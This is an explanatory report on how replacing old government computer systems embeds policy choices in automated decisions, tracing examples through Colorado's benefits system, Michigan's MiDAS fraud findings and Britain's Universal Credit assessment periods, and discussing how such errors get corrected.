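# How replacing old government computer systems fixes the values of automated decisions in place

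## How a policy becomes software when an old system is replaced

Government agencies use computer systems to work out who gets a benefit, how much tax a person owes and what happens in an immigration case. Many of these are legacy systems, meaning old systems that an agency still depends on but finds hard to change. In *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough*, Karper, Tamburri and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to aging technology, worsening documentation and the departure of people who understood the system. Digital.govt.nz's *Legacy system guidance*, written for public agencies in New Zealand, also counts the surrounding business processes as part of a legacy system. This wider definition is useful because office routines develop around what old software can do and often continue after it is replaced.

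A replacement project builds or buys a new system and moves the old one's work and data onto it. Agencies mostly start one for technical or financial reasons. The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

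None of those reasons concerns how an agency should treat claimants, but replacing a system also requires deciding this. During build time, the period from writing requirements to first live use, the builders decide which facts the system records and which rules run without a person. Their choices put into effect judgements about what matters or who bears the risk of error, whether or not anyone intended it. These judgements are embedded values.

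### From requirements to first live use

An invented claim shows where such judgements enter the software. Anna cleans offices and earns $220 a week, paid every Friday. Her employer also refunds her $60 a month in bus fares. She claims a rent allowance of $300 a month, which the law grants to anyone with "income below $1,000 a month". Claimants must return a form by the seventh of each month, and an official may accept a late form if the claimant had a good reason. This power is a discretion, meaning the law lets the official decide either way after weighing the claimant's circumstances.

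**Requirements.** The project begins with a list of what the new system must do. Policy may still be changing while the analysts write this list, a problem that *Managing the risks of legacy ICT to public service delivery* (2013), from the British National Audit Office, describes as common in the public sector. In Anna's case, the analysts need a period over which to measure income, and the law's phrase "a month" does not settle it. Suppose they add up the income received in each calendar month. Anna then earns $880 and qualifies in a month with four Fridays, but earns $1,100 and gets nothing in a month with five. If they had averaged her pay over the year, her income would have been about $953 a month and she would have qualified throughout.

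**Data schema.** The data schema is the fixed list of what a system can record about a person or case, and how the records are linked. If the builders provide one box for money received, Anna's bus fares count as income. With a separate box for refunds, the agency can leave them out. This choice interacts with the choice of period in a way that few people would guess:

| Months of allowance Anna gets in a year with 52 paydays | Fares left out | Fares counted |
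|---|---|---|
| Income added up by calendar month | 8 | 8 |
| Income averaged over the year | 12 | 0 |

The statute is the same in all four cells. When the fares count, her average rises to about $1,013, so she loses the whole allowance under averaging, even though it looks like the more generous method.

**Coding or configuring the rules.** Programmers now write the decision logic, the rules in software that turn recorded facts into an outcome such as a payment, a penalty or a refusal. Many systems keep these rules in a rules engine, which lets staff change them without changing the rest of the program. Some mistakes are unavoidable, and the rules determine who bears the consequences. Anna's form, for example, arrives on the ninth because she was in hospital. The cheapest rule to write stops the payment if the form has not arrived by the eighth, which leaves Anna to appeal. The programmers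 could instead send late cases to an official, but then the agency pays for the official's time, and some people with no good reason for being late keep their money longer.

**Moving old data.** Participants in *Understanding legacy technology in government* (2018), a post on a British government technology blog, consistently named data as the biggest problem with old systems. Agencies no longer knew how the old records were encoded, or had duplicates and could not tell which copy was authoritative. Suppose the old system stored a single monthly total of $940 for Anna, and the new one has separate boxes for wages and refunds. If the migration team enters the whole sum as wages, her refunded bus fares are recorded as earnings, and she has to prove they weren't.

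The team then tests the new system on sample cases, and the handiest standard for judging its answers is the old system. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of AI agents that moved an old system to new code, the engineer who maintained the old system counted 160 business rules and 171 database operations by hand across 12 features. This count was the baseline for checking that the new version was equivalent. That is a sensible way to make sure nothing goes missing, but a bad old rule passes the test as long as the new system repeats it.

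**First live use.** Agencies often begin with a pilot in a few offices, and someone decides how long it runs. A pilot run only in February of a non-leap year would miss Anna's problem, because that month has exactly four Fridays. A longer pilot costs more and delays the launch for everyone else.

### Why old features survive

The calendar month in Anna's case may not have been anyone's policy. Perhaps the old system added up income by calendar month because computer time was once expensive and the agency ran the calculation monthly. The new team finds the feature in the manual, assumes it is policy and writes it down as a requirement. Copying an old system's features into its replacement without asking whether they are still wanted is called legacy carry-over. *Replacing legacy systems*, by the former US government digital team 18F, recommends mapping who uses a system, what they can change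 and which laws guide it before changing any part of it.

How often agencies skip that work is hard to say. *The Legacy Problem in Government Agencies* (Alexandrova, Rapanotti and Horrocks, 2015) is the best-known study of the question, but it is small. It draws on 36 full and three partial survey responses from about 30 agencies in North America and Europe, and on interviews with eight practitioners. Asked how much of an old system carries over into the new one, 5.71 percent of respondents said almost all features and 37.14 percent said a lot. Together that is about 43 percent, or 15 people if 35 answered the question, as the percentages suggest. Only 8.57 percent said that nothing carried over.

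The most common reason was to limit changes to the agency's operations, which about 64 percent said was always or often a cause. About 58 percent pointed to users' habits, and the same share pointed to laws or policies that required the feature. Some of the copying counted in the 43 percent may therefore have been done to comply with the law. But the researchers note that lawmakers had often written such policies around the technology of the time, and one interviewee described a project that got the legislation changed.

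An agency can reproduce its old process even when it buys a ready-made product. About 70 percent of respondents said that their organisation always or often replaced old systems with ready-made commercial software, and interviewees reported that suppliers then framed the discussion of what the agency needed. Some suppliers pushed for new ways of working. One kept offering, at extra cost, to customise the product until the agency had what the interviewee called "a literal translation" of the old process. For Anna, the choice between a calendar month and a yearly average could depend on which option the product has as standard and what the supplier charges for the other.

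The survey has serious weaknesses. Alexandrova and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and online professional groups and could not calculate a response rate. The respondents, about 69 percent of whom worked in local government, gave impressions of their own organisations, and nobody compared an old system with its successor feature by feature. The answers are also more than ten years old.

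Later research supports the mechanism more than the number. Alexandrova and Rapanotti (2019), in *Requirements analysis gamification in legacy system replacement projects*, describe a cycle in which agencies customise new software to fit working practices that arose from the old software's limitations. They designed a discussion game for requirements meetings and tried it with practitioners in two government agencies. Anonymity, competition and role play made participants more critical of inherited requirements, which suggests that some of those requirements had survived through deference and habit. *Beyond Like-for-Like* (2025), from a physics laboratory, warns from experience that a straight copy of an old application also copies its problems, but it gives advice and doesn't count cases.

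The most recent evidence comes from a multinational energy company, where Karper and colleagues helped staff specify a replacement for software that processes emissions data. The staff generally found the new requirements clear and correct, but they disagreed substantially about which of the required functions the old system already had. The difficulty is general, even though emissions reports differ greatly from rent allowances. An agency can hardly decide whether to keep a rule if its own staff do not know the rule exists. Karper and colleagues also note that studies of this side of modernisation are still scarce, so there are few other figures to compare with those from 2015.

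### Citron's argument and the Colorado system

Programmers can also change rules when they turn them into code. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that such changes are unavoidable and that neither the public nor the courts get to examine them.

The argument rests on a distinction in American administrative law. An agency owes a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and it usually has to let the public comment before it makes a general rule. A programmer who miscodes a rule has in effect made a new general rule without public comment. The software then applies that rule to one person after another, and the letters they receive don't mention that the rule has changed, so neither safeguard catches the error.

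Citron gives several reasons why software can differ from the policy it is meant to carry out. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, and programmers seldom know the policy field. They also prefer questions with a yes or no answer. Federal law at the time limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials also contribute, because software can make permanent the informal shortcuts they took at the counter.

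Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into its decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the rules engine. The pilot lasted 20 days. Between the launch and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law contained, and it took two years to fix even though newspapers had reported it. The system also required caseworkers to enter whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", a category found in neither federal nor state policy.

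The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The food stamp error rate rose from about 2.93 percent before the launch to 7.42 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 percent. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications they sampled and in 41 percent of the Medicaid cases. Some errors favoured claimants, and the federal government sought more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps.

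These figures include errors caused by wrong rules and errors caused by wrong facts. The system kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision), so people could not readily tell which kind of error had affected them. The 900 rules are therefore better evidence for Citron's argument than the error rates. Citron herself describes Colorado as a worst case, so it cannot show that programmers *always* change the rules.

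In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing how a policy becomes software. They gave 15 teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, covering debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and asked each team to build a tool that would advise a debtor. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. A correct tool had to treat the three kinds of debt independently, and two of the 15 tools did, one from each type of team. The participants did not notice their errors, and in half of the mixed teams the legal expert took no part in testing.

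The statute forgives student loans where repayment would cause "undue hardship", and courts have developed standards for judging that. Five of the six mixed teams made the standard stricter, largely because the lawyers thought a computer needed sharp categories. Several of them replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the official poverty line, which is harsher than the practice of many courts. Anna's "good reason" could be narrowed in the same way to a hospital letter dated before the seventh. The participants were students working in a laboratory, so their failure rate is weak evidence about an agency with a testing department. The belief that a computer needs sharp categories is less specific to students. Burdon (2024) likewise distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory ways of reading a legal text, which lead to different choices when someone codes it.

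### Who can correct a system, and what they can see

Correction involves stopping a harmful process, changing it so that future decisions are right, and repairing past decisions. Anna's agency could stop the automatic cut-off in an afternoon. To change it, the agency needs new code and officials with time to read people's reasons. To repair past decisions, it must find everyone who lost an allowance while in hospital, and it cannot search for these people if the data schema has no place for a reason. Colorado had a cruder version of this problem. Citron reports that the state's system could not produce a list of the people whose benefits it had ended.

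Delay makes these problems harder to fix. Lock-in means that changing an earlier choice would take so much time or money, or carry so much risk, that the choice persists even after people have reason to change it. While Colorado's rules stayed wrong, officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get past the errors. These workarounds help the immediate claimant, but they also leave false information in the files, which anyone repairing old decisions or moving the data to the next system then has to correct.

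Caseworkers are best placed to notice a bad result, but in Colorado, where they reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, their review did not help much. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking it. Correcting bad results then depends on people outside the office.

Courts can order agencies to fix their software, but only when someone suspects a problem and sues. In 2006 a federal judge ordered New York City agencies to fix a system whose food stamp menu had no option for certain immigrants who had suffered domestic abuse, which kept them from applying. Courts can also compel testimony. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) recounts how Arkansas replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with an algorithm, which reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Under cross-examination,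 the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors and often lacked the expertise to find them, and the court barred the state from using the system. In an ordinary benefits hearing, however, Citron argues that courts are unlikely to require an expert to explain the code, because the expert would cost too much for a single claim.

Auditors can sample files across the whole caseload or run test cases without waiting for a complaint, as reviewers in Texas did in 2007 when they found wrong food stamp decisions in four cases out of six. Auditors and ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, can usually recommend changes but not order them. Ombudsmen can often ask for internal papers, and because they see many complaints, they may spot a pattern that each claimant takes for bad luck.

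Legislatures have the most power, because they can rewrite the law or withhold money, but they also have the most distant view. They receive totals and testimony and seldom see the decision logic. In 2007, Texas lawmakers passed a bill requiring the state's benefits system to comply with federal law, which already applied to it.

Giving lawyers code that they can read might narrow the gap. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for this. Its creators gave French lawyers a two-hour course, then tested them on code with a deliberate bug. Of the seven lawyers who said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, two spotted the bug. The creators found the result encouraging for such short training, and the lawyers were working with unfamiliar American tax law. Even so, a reviewer's signature on the code would have given Anna little protection.

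### Seven systems with a paper trail

Seven government systems have enough public records to trace a choice from the time the system was built. They are Michigan's unemployment insurance system, Universal Credit in Britain, Australia's system of job seeker penalties, Australia's abandoned replacement for its welfare calculation system, the British immigration casework system, the Dutch tax on savings and Denmark's automated debt collection system. They can be compared because audits, judgments, contract notices and reports by ombudsmen and parliaments show what the builders fixed in place, who noticed and what it took to correct it.

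Choosing cases this way biases the sample towards failure. Auditors focus on expensive and risky projects. When GAO reviewed 16 critical federal technology purchases, most of them intended to replace or modernise legacy systems, it found many at high risk of security threats, technical trouble or overspending. If a project team asks the right question about bus fares and Anna's allowance arrives every month, no judge writes about it. The seven cases can show how a choice becomes hard to undo, but not what share of replacement projects go wrong or whether keeping the old system would have done less harm. All seven also come from rich countries where courts and auditors publish their findings.

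Another gap is the choices that nobody noticed. Citron thought Colorado's invalid rules might well have stayed hidden if the system had failed less spectacularly. A rule that takes a small sum from people who never complain leads to no court judgment or audit, and it may last longer than anything in the seven files.

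## Michigan's unemployment insurance system and its automatic fraud findings

Like every American state, Michigan runs its own unemployment insurance. Employers pay a tax, and people who lose their jobs draw a weekly benefit while they look for work. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). For the next 22 months the agency used MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud, fine them up to four times the disputed amount, and take the money from their wages and tax refunds. In many cases no official made any of these decisions. When the agency later reviewed the findings the computer had made alone, it reversed 93 percent.

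### What the state ordered

The project took shape during a budget crisis. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 percent and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The new system's official goals were more routine and included better customer service, more accurate data and better security, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

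Most public information about how MiDAS was built comes from a lawsuit by five claimants, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, especially a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped write the request for proposals and then ran the project office. FAST Enterprises won the contract in August 2011 and adapted its ready-made tax software, GenTax. The claimants also sued a third contractor, the analytics company SAS Institute, which was no longer a defendant by the time of the ruling.

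Michigan made the most important choice in its request for proposals, when it called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and could decide a case on the information it had when someone did not answer a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court's March 2021 ruling in the same case, the old mainframe system required human discretion, and its questionnaires and notices gave specific facts. The replacement left out a feature of the old process that had protected claimants, so legacy carry-over, the unexamined copying of old features, doesn't explain what went wrong in Michigan.

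CSG urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. It also advised cutting the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake. But it wanted the form to make clear that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, and it wanted an examiner to review each decision the computer recommended. The agency built the system without the clearer form or the compulsory review. Even CSG's version favoured the computer's recommendations, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

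The agency itself wrote the decision logic as "logic trees" that set out the ways a claimant could count as having misled it. FAST then coded these trees.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The case of Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, shows how the steps fitted together. She drew benefits from March to June 2014.

MiDAS compared the wages that employers had paid with those that claimants had reported, and flagged discrepancies. In Cole's case, the agency suspected unreported wages in the weeks from April 5 to June 28, and its notice stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each. Those 13 weeks make up a calendar quarter, which suggests that the agency had divided one total of about $9,535 evenly. CSG had recommended this practice, called income spreading, for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It lets the agency calculate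 an exact debt without knowing in which weeks the claimant earned the money. Someone who earns $9,535 in the last five weeks of a quarter is not eligible for benefits in those weeks but may well be eligible in the other eight. Income spreading counts the money against her in all 13.

The system then issued a questionnaire on February 12, 2015, more than seven months after Cole's last week of benefits. Because she had chosen electronic correspondence, it went to her online account, and an email told her to look there. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. Cole testified that she never received the email. Other claimants had moved, and the agency's letters went to their old addresses. Michelle Davison's first notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency her new address soon afterwards, but it never sent the questionnaire again. In effect, the agency treated sending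 a message as proof that someone had read it, so it did not have to check, and claimants bore the risk of a lost letter.

If a claimant did not answer in time, the logic trees required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. On February 26, the system moved Cole's case from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant had indicated that she did not mean to give false information. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, but MiDAS had no programming that could determine it. The rule treated claimants as dishonest even if they had failed to answer because they had moved or stopped checking an old account. The agency's previous form included a warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, but the new form omitted it.

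Michigan law also imposed a penalty of four times the overpayment when the overpayment was $500 or more. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* calls this by far the highest rate in the country. The agency demanded that Cole repay $362 for each of her 13 weeks. The table compares her bill with that of a hypothetical claimant who earned the same total in only five of those weeks. It also shows what each would owe if the agency had treated the overpayment as a mistake.

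| | Benefits to repay | Fourfold penalty | Total with a fraud finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole, wages spread over 13 weeks | $4,706 | $18,824 | $23,530 |
| Invented claimant, wages counted in 5 weeks | $1,810 | $7,240 | $9,050 |

The ruling gives Cole's total as $24,530, but the amounts it lists add up to $23,530. Together, the two defaults raise the invented claimant's debt from $1,810 to $23,530, thirteen times as much.

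The claimant had 30 days to appeal. MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After 30 days the finding became final. The system then sent demands for payment and intercepted tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. Cole said she first heard of the matter from a debt statement in the summer of 2016. The agency took $5,983.71 from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, in this way between 2014 and 2016.

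Neither woman is clearly innocent. Both later admitted fraud in settlements they signed in their bankruptcy proceedings, although Mendyk maintained in the lawsuit that she had misreported her wages by mistake. Their files are good evidence of how the system reached its conclusions, but judging how often those conclusions were wrong requires the larger counts.

### The 93 percent and the number of people

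The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists two relevant audits, one of MiDAS in February 2016 and one of the agency's services to claimants that spring. The MiDAS audit showed a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of the appeals that did not involve fraud. This figure covers only decisions that people contested, so it can't serve as an error rate for all decisions. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the other audit found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

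The 93 percent comes from the agency's own review of its fraud cases, which became public in December 2016. It applies to determinations made by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). The agency had good reason to defend its findings, so reviewing its own work is unlikely to have inflated the figure. A reversal means only that the accusation of fraud did not stand, and some of the people accused may still have received benefits they were not entitled to.

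The percentage has since been applied to more cases than it describes. Kohl applies it to all of the more than 60,000 fraud determinations of the period, which would mean about 56,000 false findings. In the next sentence, she puts the number of people wrongly accused at 40,000.

A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed about 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). So many findings probably failed despite staff involvement because employees used the same logic trees as the computer and also had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. Cases that reached staff may also have differed from the rest, so the gap between 93 and 47.5 percent does not reliably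 measure the effect of human involvement.

These reviews also help to explain why accounts of the scandal give such different numbers of victims:

- **About 20,000** is the number of people whom the agency acknowledged it had falsely accused through fully automatic decisions.
- **About 40,000** is the number of people wrongly accused according to Carr and Kohl. Neither explains how it was counted, and it is higher than the agency's own results up to May 2017 would suggest.
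- **About 34,000** has a less certain origin, but it is close to the sum of the reversals. If 47.5 percent of the 28,000 cases failed, that makes 13,300, and adding the 20,000 gives a little over 33,000. On this reading it would count cases, and one person could have several.

Missing data and unreadable forms caused errors in addition to those caused by bad rules. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, used appeal decisions and internal records to show that some mainframe data was lost in the move. MiDAS decided cases going back to 2007, and CSG itself reported in May 2014 that the documents behind converted cases were often no longer available. The system also could not read some forms claimants faxed in. Robert Kester had correctly reported that he quit his job, but the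 agency still accused him of fraud. It is unknown how many findings came from lost records and how many from the logic trees, because state officials refused to say whether the conversion had failed.

### Stopping, changing and repairing

People inside and outside the agency had objected early. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once directed the agency and later led its policy unit, testified that he advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". On April 29, 2014, an administrative law judge, who hears appeals against agency decisions, threw out the finding against Kester and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. The agency stopped the automatic findings more than 15 months later, on August 7, 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said she ordered this because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often.

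She did not accept that the practice had been unlawful. When a federal Labor Department official wrote in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. The Labor Department formally found a violation that November. To stop the practice, the agency had only needed to deactivate one function, which it could do without agreeing on what had been wrong.

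Changing the rules took longer. In early 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and review the old findings. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement also codified the practices the agency had adopted since the shutdown. State lawmakers later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified and reduced the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent.

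Compensating people took the longest. The first review led to repayments of $5.4 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds returned only the money the agency had taken, and some people had meanwhile lost homes or gone bankrupt. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in the state courts in 2015, sought damages for such losses. In January 2024 a court approved a settlement in which the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each.

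Even that left some findings in place. The automatic findings have ended, but Kohl, who has represented claimants, reports that the agency still treats a decision as final if nobody appealed within 30 days, even when the person never received it. Kohl also reports that the agency was still taking money from some people's wages on that basis.

### Whether the suppliers can be held liable

FAST and CSG argued that the agency had made every decision and that they had only followed its instructions. In March 2021, the U.S. District Court refused to dismiss the claims against them. Under the law it applied, a company can share responsibility for a violation of constitutional rights if its work foreseeably led to the violation. CSG had recommended income spreading and encouraged more fraud findings. FAST had built the system, and testimony conflicted on whether its employees helped write the questionnaires.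 The judge thought FAST's argument was stronger than CSG's because FAST may have had little control over the policies, but he left the question for a trial.

He also rejected the defence that FAST had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Michigan law at the time required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and software is not a representative. In 2019, a federal appeals court had written in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, an earlier ruling in the same dispute, that "MiDAS did not create itself", and the judge used that remark against FAST.

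Before the case returned to the appeals court, the District Court refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left only their individual claims. In June 2023 the appeals court gave immunity to Geskey and Moffett-Massey, the last two officials in the case (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*). It held that they had not violated any clearly established law, because the four remaining claimants had already stopped drawing benefits when the agency accused them and could have appealed before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and the claims against the two companies were still pending. The litigation had shown that a supplier can face trial for the rules it helps to install, but it had not made either company pay.

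### The second replacement

MiDAS, which was built to find fraud without staff, also could not easily be adapted to detect new kinds of fraud. During the pandemic, Congress created new unemployment benefits, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that MiDAS lacked the programming to find fraud on some of these claims, such as those involving false documents, and so could not impose the related penalties. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* reports that an audit found the agency had set penalties too low about half the time and might have missed $840 million.

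In November 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS with a version of uFACTS, Deloitte's ready-made product. Deloitte already supported unemployment systems in 15 states, including California and Florida. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) lists a cost of more than $78 million over ten years. The agency expected the system to be fully running in 2025 and promised less custom coding and a "robust and comprehensive fraud detection program".

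The replacement project fell behind schedule. Clark and Gleason (2025), in *UIA Replacement Project*, a presentation to state legislators, report that the first warning signs appeared within months of the project's start in May 2023 and that Deloitte was sent a corrective action plan that December. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026), the tax part of the new system, MiUI, went live in February 2026. The benefits part followed on November 9, 2026, after a week in which the agency closed its offices and phone lines to transfer its records. MiUI is now fully in use, and the old online accounts are permanently closed.

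The agency could not lawfully have kept some of its old fraud policy, because the legislature had banned findings by computer alone and cut the penalty. Clark and Gleason's slides cover test results, deadlines and the choice of which old data to convert, but not income spreading, the questionnaire deadline or the treatment of claimants who did not respond. A slide on independent checks of the project is copyrighted by CSG, which had managed the building of MiDAS. Neither the 2022 announcement nor Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) explains whether anyone reviewed the old rules on these points before Deloitte configured its product. The agency may have copied them, dropped them or accepted the uFACTS defaults, and a claimant has no easy way to find out which.

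The launch of MiUI gave one example of how the agency now handles a mismatch it caused. MiUI requires claimants to confirm their eligibility every week, rather than every two weeks as under MiDAS, and the agency expected the change to produce false notices of lateness. People who get one still receive a fact-finding questionnaire and are supposed to answer it promptly. But the agency announced in advance that it would review each case individually and that in most of them it would find that the person was not late or had a good reason.

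## Universal Credit in Britain and the monthly assessment period

The rule that caused trouble in Britain was easier to find than Michigan's logic trees because ministers put it in the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, which both Houses of Parliament approved. Under this rule, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts wages in the month they arrive, even if the person earned them in another. When an employer pays a day or two early because of a weekend, two wage payments can fall in one month and none in the next. The claimant may then get less benefit in total over the two months.

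Universal Credit tops up low wages and supports people without work. It replaces six benefits: Income Support, Housing Benefit, Child Tax Credit, Working Tax Credit, and the income-based forms of Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance (Griffiths, 2021, *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*). Many of the old benefits were weekly, while tax credits were based on a family's annual income, so a family could be overpaid and have to repay the money. DWP wanted awards to follow earnings closely enough to avoid such debts, and it chose one assessment period for all claimants.

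### What the month does

The assessment period starts on the day a person's entitlement begins and lasts a calendar month. The next one normally starts on the same day of the following month. Ministers chose a monthly period for social reasons, arguing that about 75 percent of workers received their wages monthly and that a monthly benefit would teach claimants to budget and prepare them for monthly pay. The software uses the period's start and end dates to look up each claimant's earnings, so a wage that arrives on the last day of one period reduces a different award from a wage that arrives a day later. Anyone who wants to change the policy therefore has to change the data and the calculation too.

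The earnings figures come from the tax office, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), to which most employers report every time they pay their staff. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes the process, partly in DWP's own words. Every day, DWP sends HMRC a list of claimants in work and gets back their pay data. When a claimant's assessment period ends, the software adds up the pay reported during it, works out the deduction and sends the award for payment. If HMRC has sent no pay data, DWP normally treats the person as having earned nothing.

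Employers also tell HMRC how often they pay each person. DWP uses this information for policy work but not to calculate awards, according to evidence in the Court of Appeal case *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). So when two wages fall in one period, nothing in the calculation shows that they are pay for two separate months. Lord Freud, the minister who helped design the benefit, had wanted to use live salary data from the bank payment system instead of employers' reports. According to CPAG, he thought those reports would inevitably differ from what some people received.

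### What a second payday costs

DWP first works out a maximum award from the claimant's rent, children and other needs. People with children, or whose health limits their ability to work, can earn a certain amount each month before DWP deducts anything. This is the work allowance. Above it, DWP deducts a fixed share of earnings, called the taper rate:

deduction = taper rate × (earnings − work allowance)

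In 2023 the taper rate was 55 percent, and the allowance for people who got help with housing costs was £379 a month. A hypothetical claimant has a maximum award of £1,200 and a wage of £800 a month.

| | Award for first period | Award for second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | £968.45 | £968.45 | £1,936.90 |
| Both wages in the first period | £528.45 | £1,200.00 | £1,728.45 |

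She earns £1,600 either way, but the second pattern costs her £208.45. In the period without a wage she has no earnings to set the allowance against, and she cannot carry it over. The loss is the taper rate times the allowance, 0.55 × £379, and is the same for any wage at or above the allowance, as long as the award for the double period stays above zero. If two wages reduce the award to zero, the rest of the deduction has no effect, so the total loss is smaller. But the household then gets no Universal Credit for that period, and Griffiths found that some couples had to claim again the next month.

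The same formula gives a loss of about £121 at 2018 rates and £184 at 2020 rates. The taper rate has since fallen, but the allowance has risen by a larger proportion.

### The Johnson case

Four working single mothers challenged the rule in 2018. Lady Justice Rose gave the leading judgment when the Court of Appeal decided the case, *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, in 2020. One of the four, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month as a school dinner lady, paid on the last working day. She applied for Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job, after Jobcentre staff told her to complete the form there and then. Her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next.

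In 2018, a claimant with those dates who was paid at the end of each month had four assessment periods without a wage. Losing the allowance in all four cost about £484 at that year's rates, close to Johnson's own estimate of £500. Her award also varied between about £480 and more than £900, although her job and family had not changed.

Whether claimants had this problem depended on the date of their claim. The sister of Claire Woods, another of the mothers, never had it because her assessment periods began on the 15th. Woods turned down a promotion because receiving two of the higher wages in one period would have left her with no award, and she later took less suitable jobs with more convenient paydays. She had also tried closing her claim and starting again, but anyone who reclaims within six months keeps the old dates. Two of the other mothers asked their employers to move their payday,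 but the employers refused. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants.

The High Court had ruled for the mothers in 2019 because it found that DWP was misreading its own regulations. Under these, earnings are to be "based on" the amounts received in a period, and the judges thought this wording left room for adjustment. Lady Justice Rose disagreed, "with some reluctance". Ministers had written the rule so that a computer could apply it without an official deciding which month each payment belonged to. She thought the court should read the words with that purpose in mind, so the plan to automate the benefit helped determine their legal meaning.

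That left the question of whether it was irrational for DWP not to make an exception. To succeed, the mothers had to show that no reasonable minister would have made that choice. DWP accepted that the effect on them was arbitrary and served no policy, but argued that the system needed simple rules and that changing it would cost too much. Neil Couling, the official in charge of the programme, said the software had already cost £1.3 billion and needed about another £1 billion. He estimated that a calculator able to move assessment periods would add at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. His colleague Debbie McMahon also said the calculator would have to be rebuilt, but put the minimum cost at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. None of the mothers' witnesses was a software specialist who could have tested either estimate.

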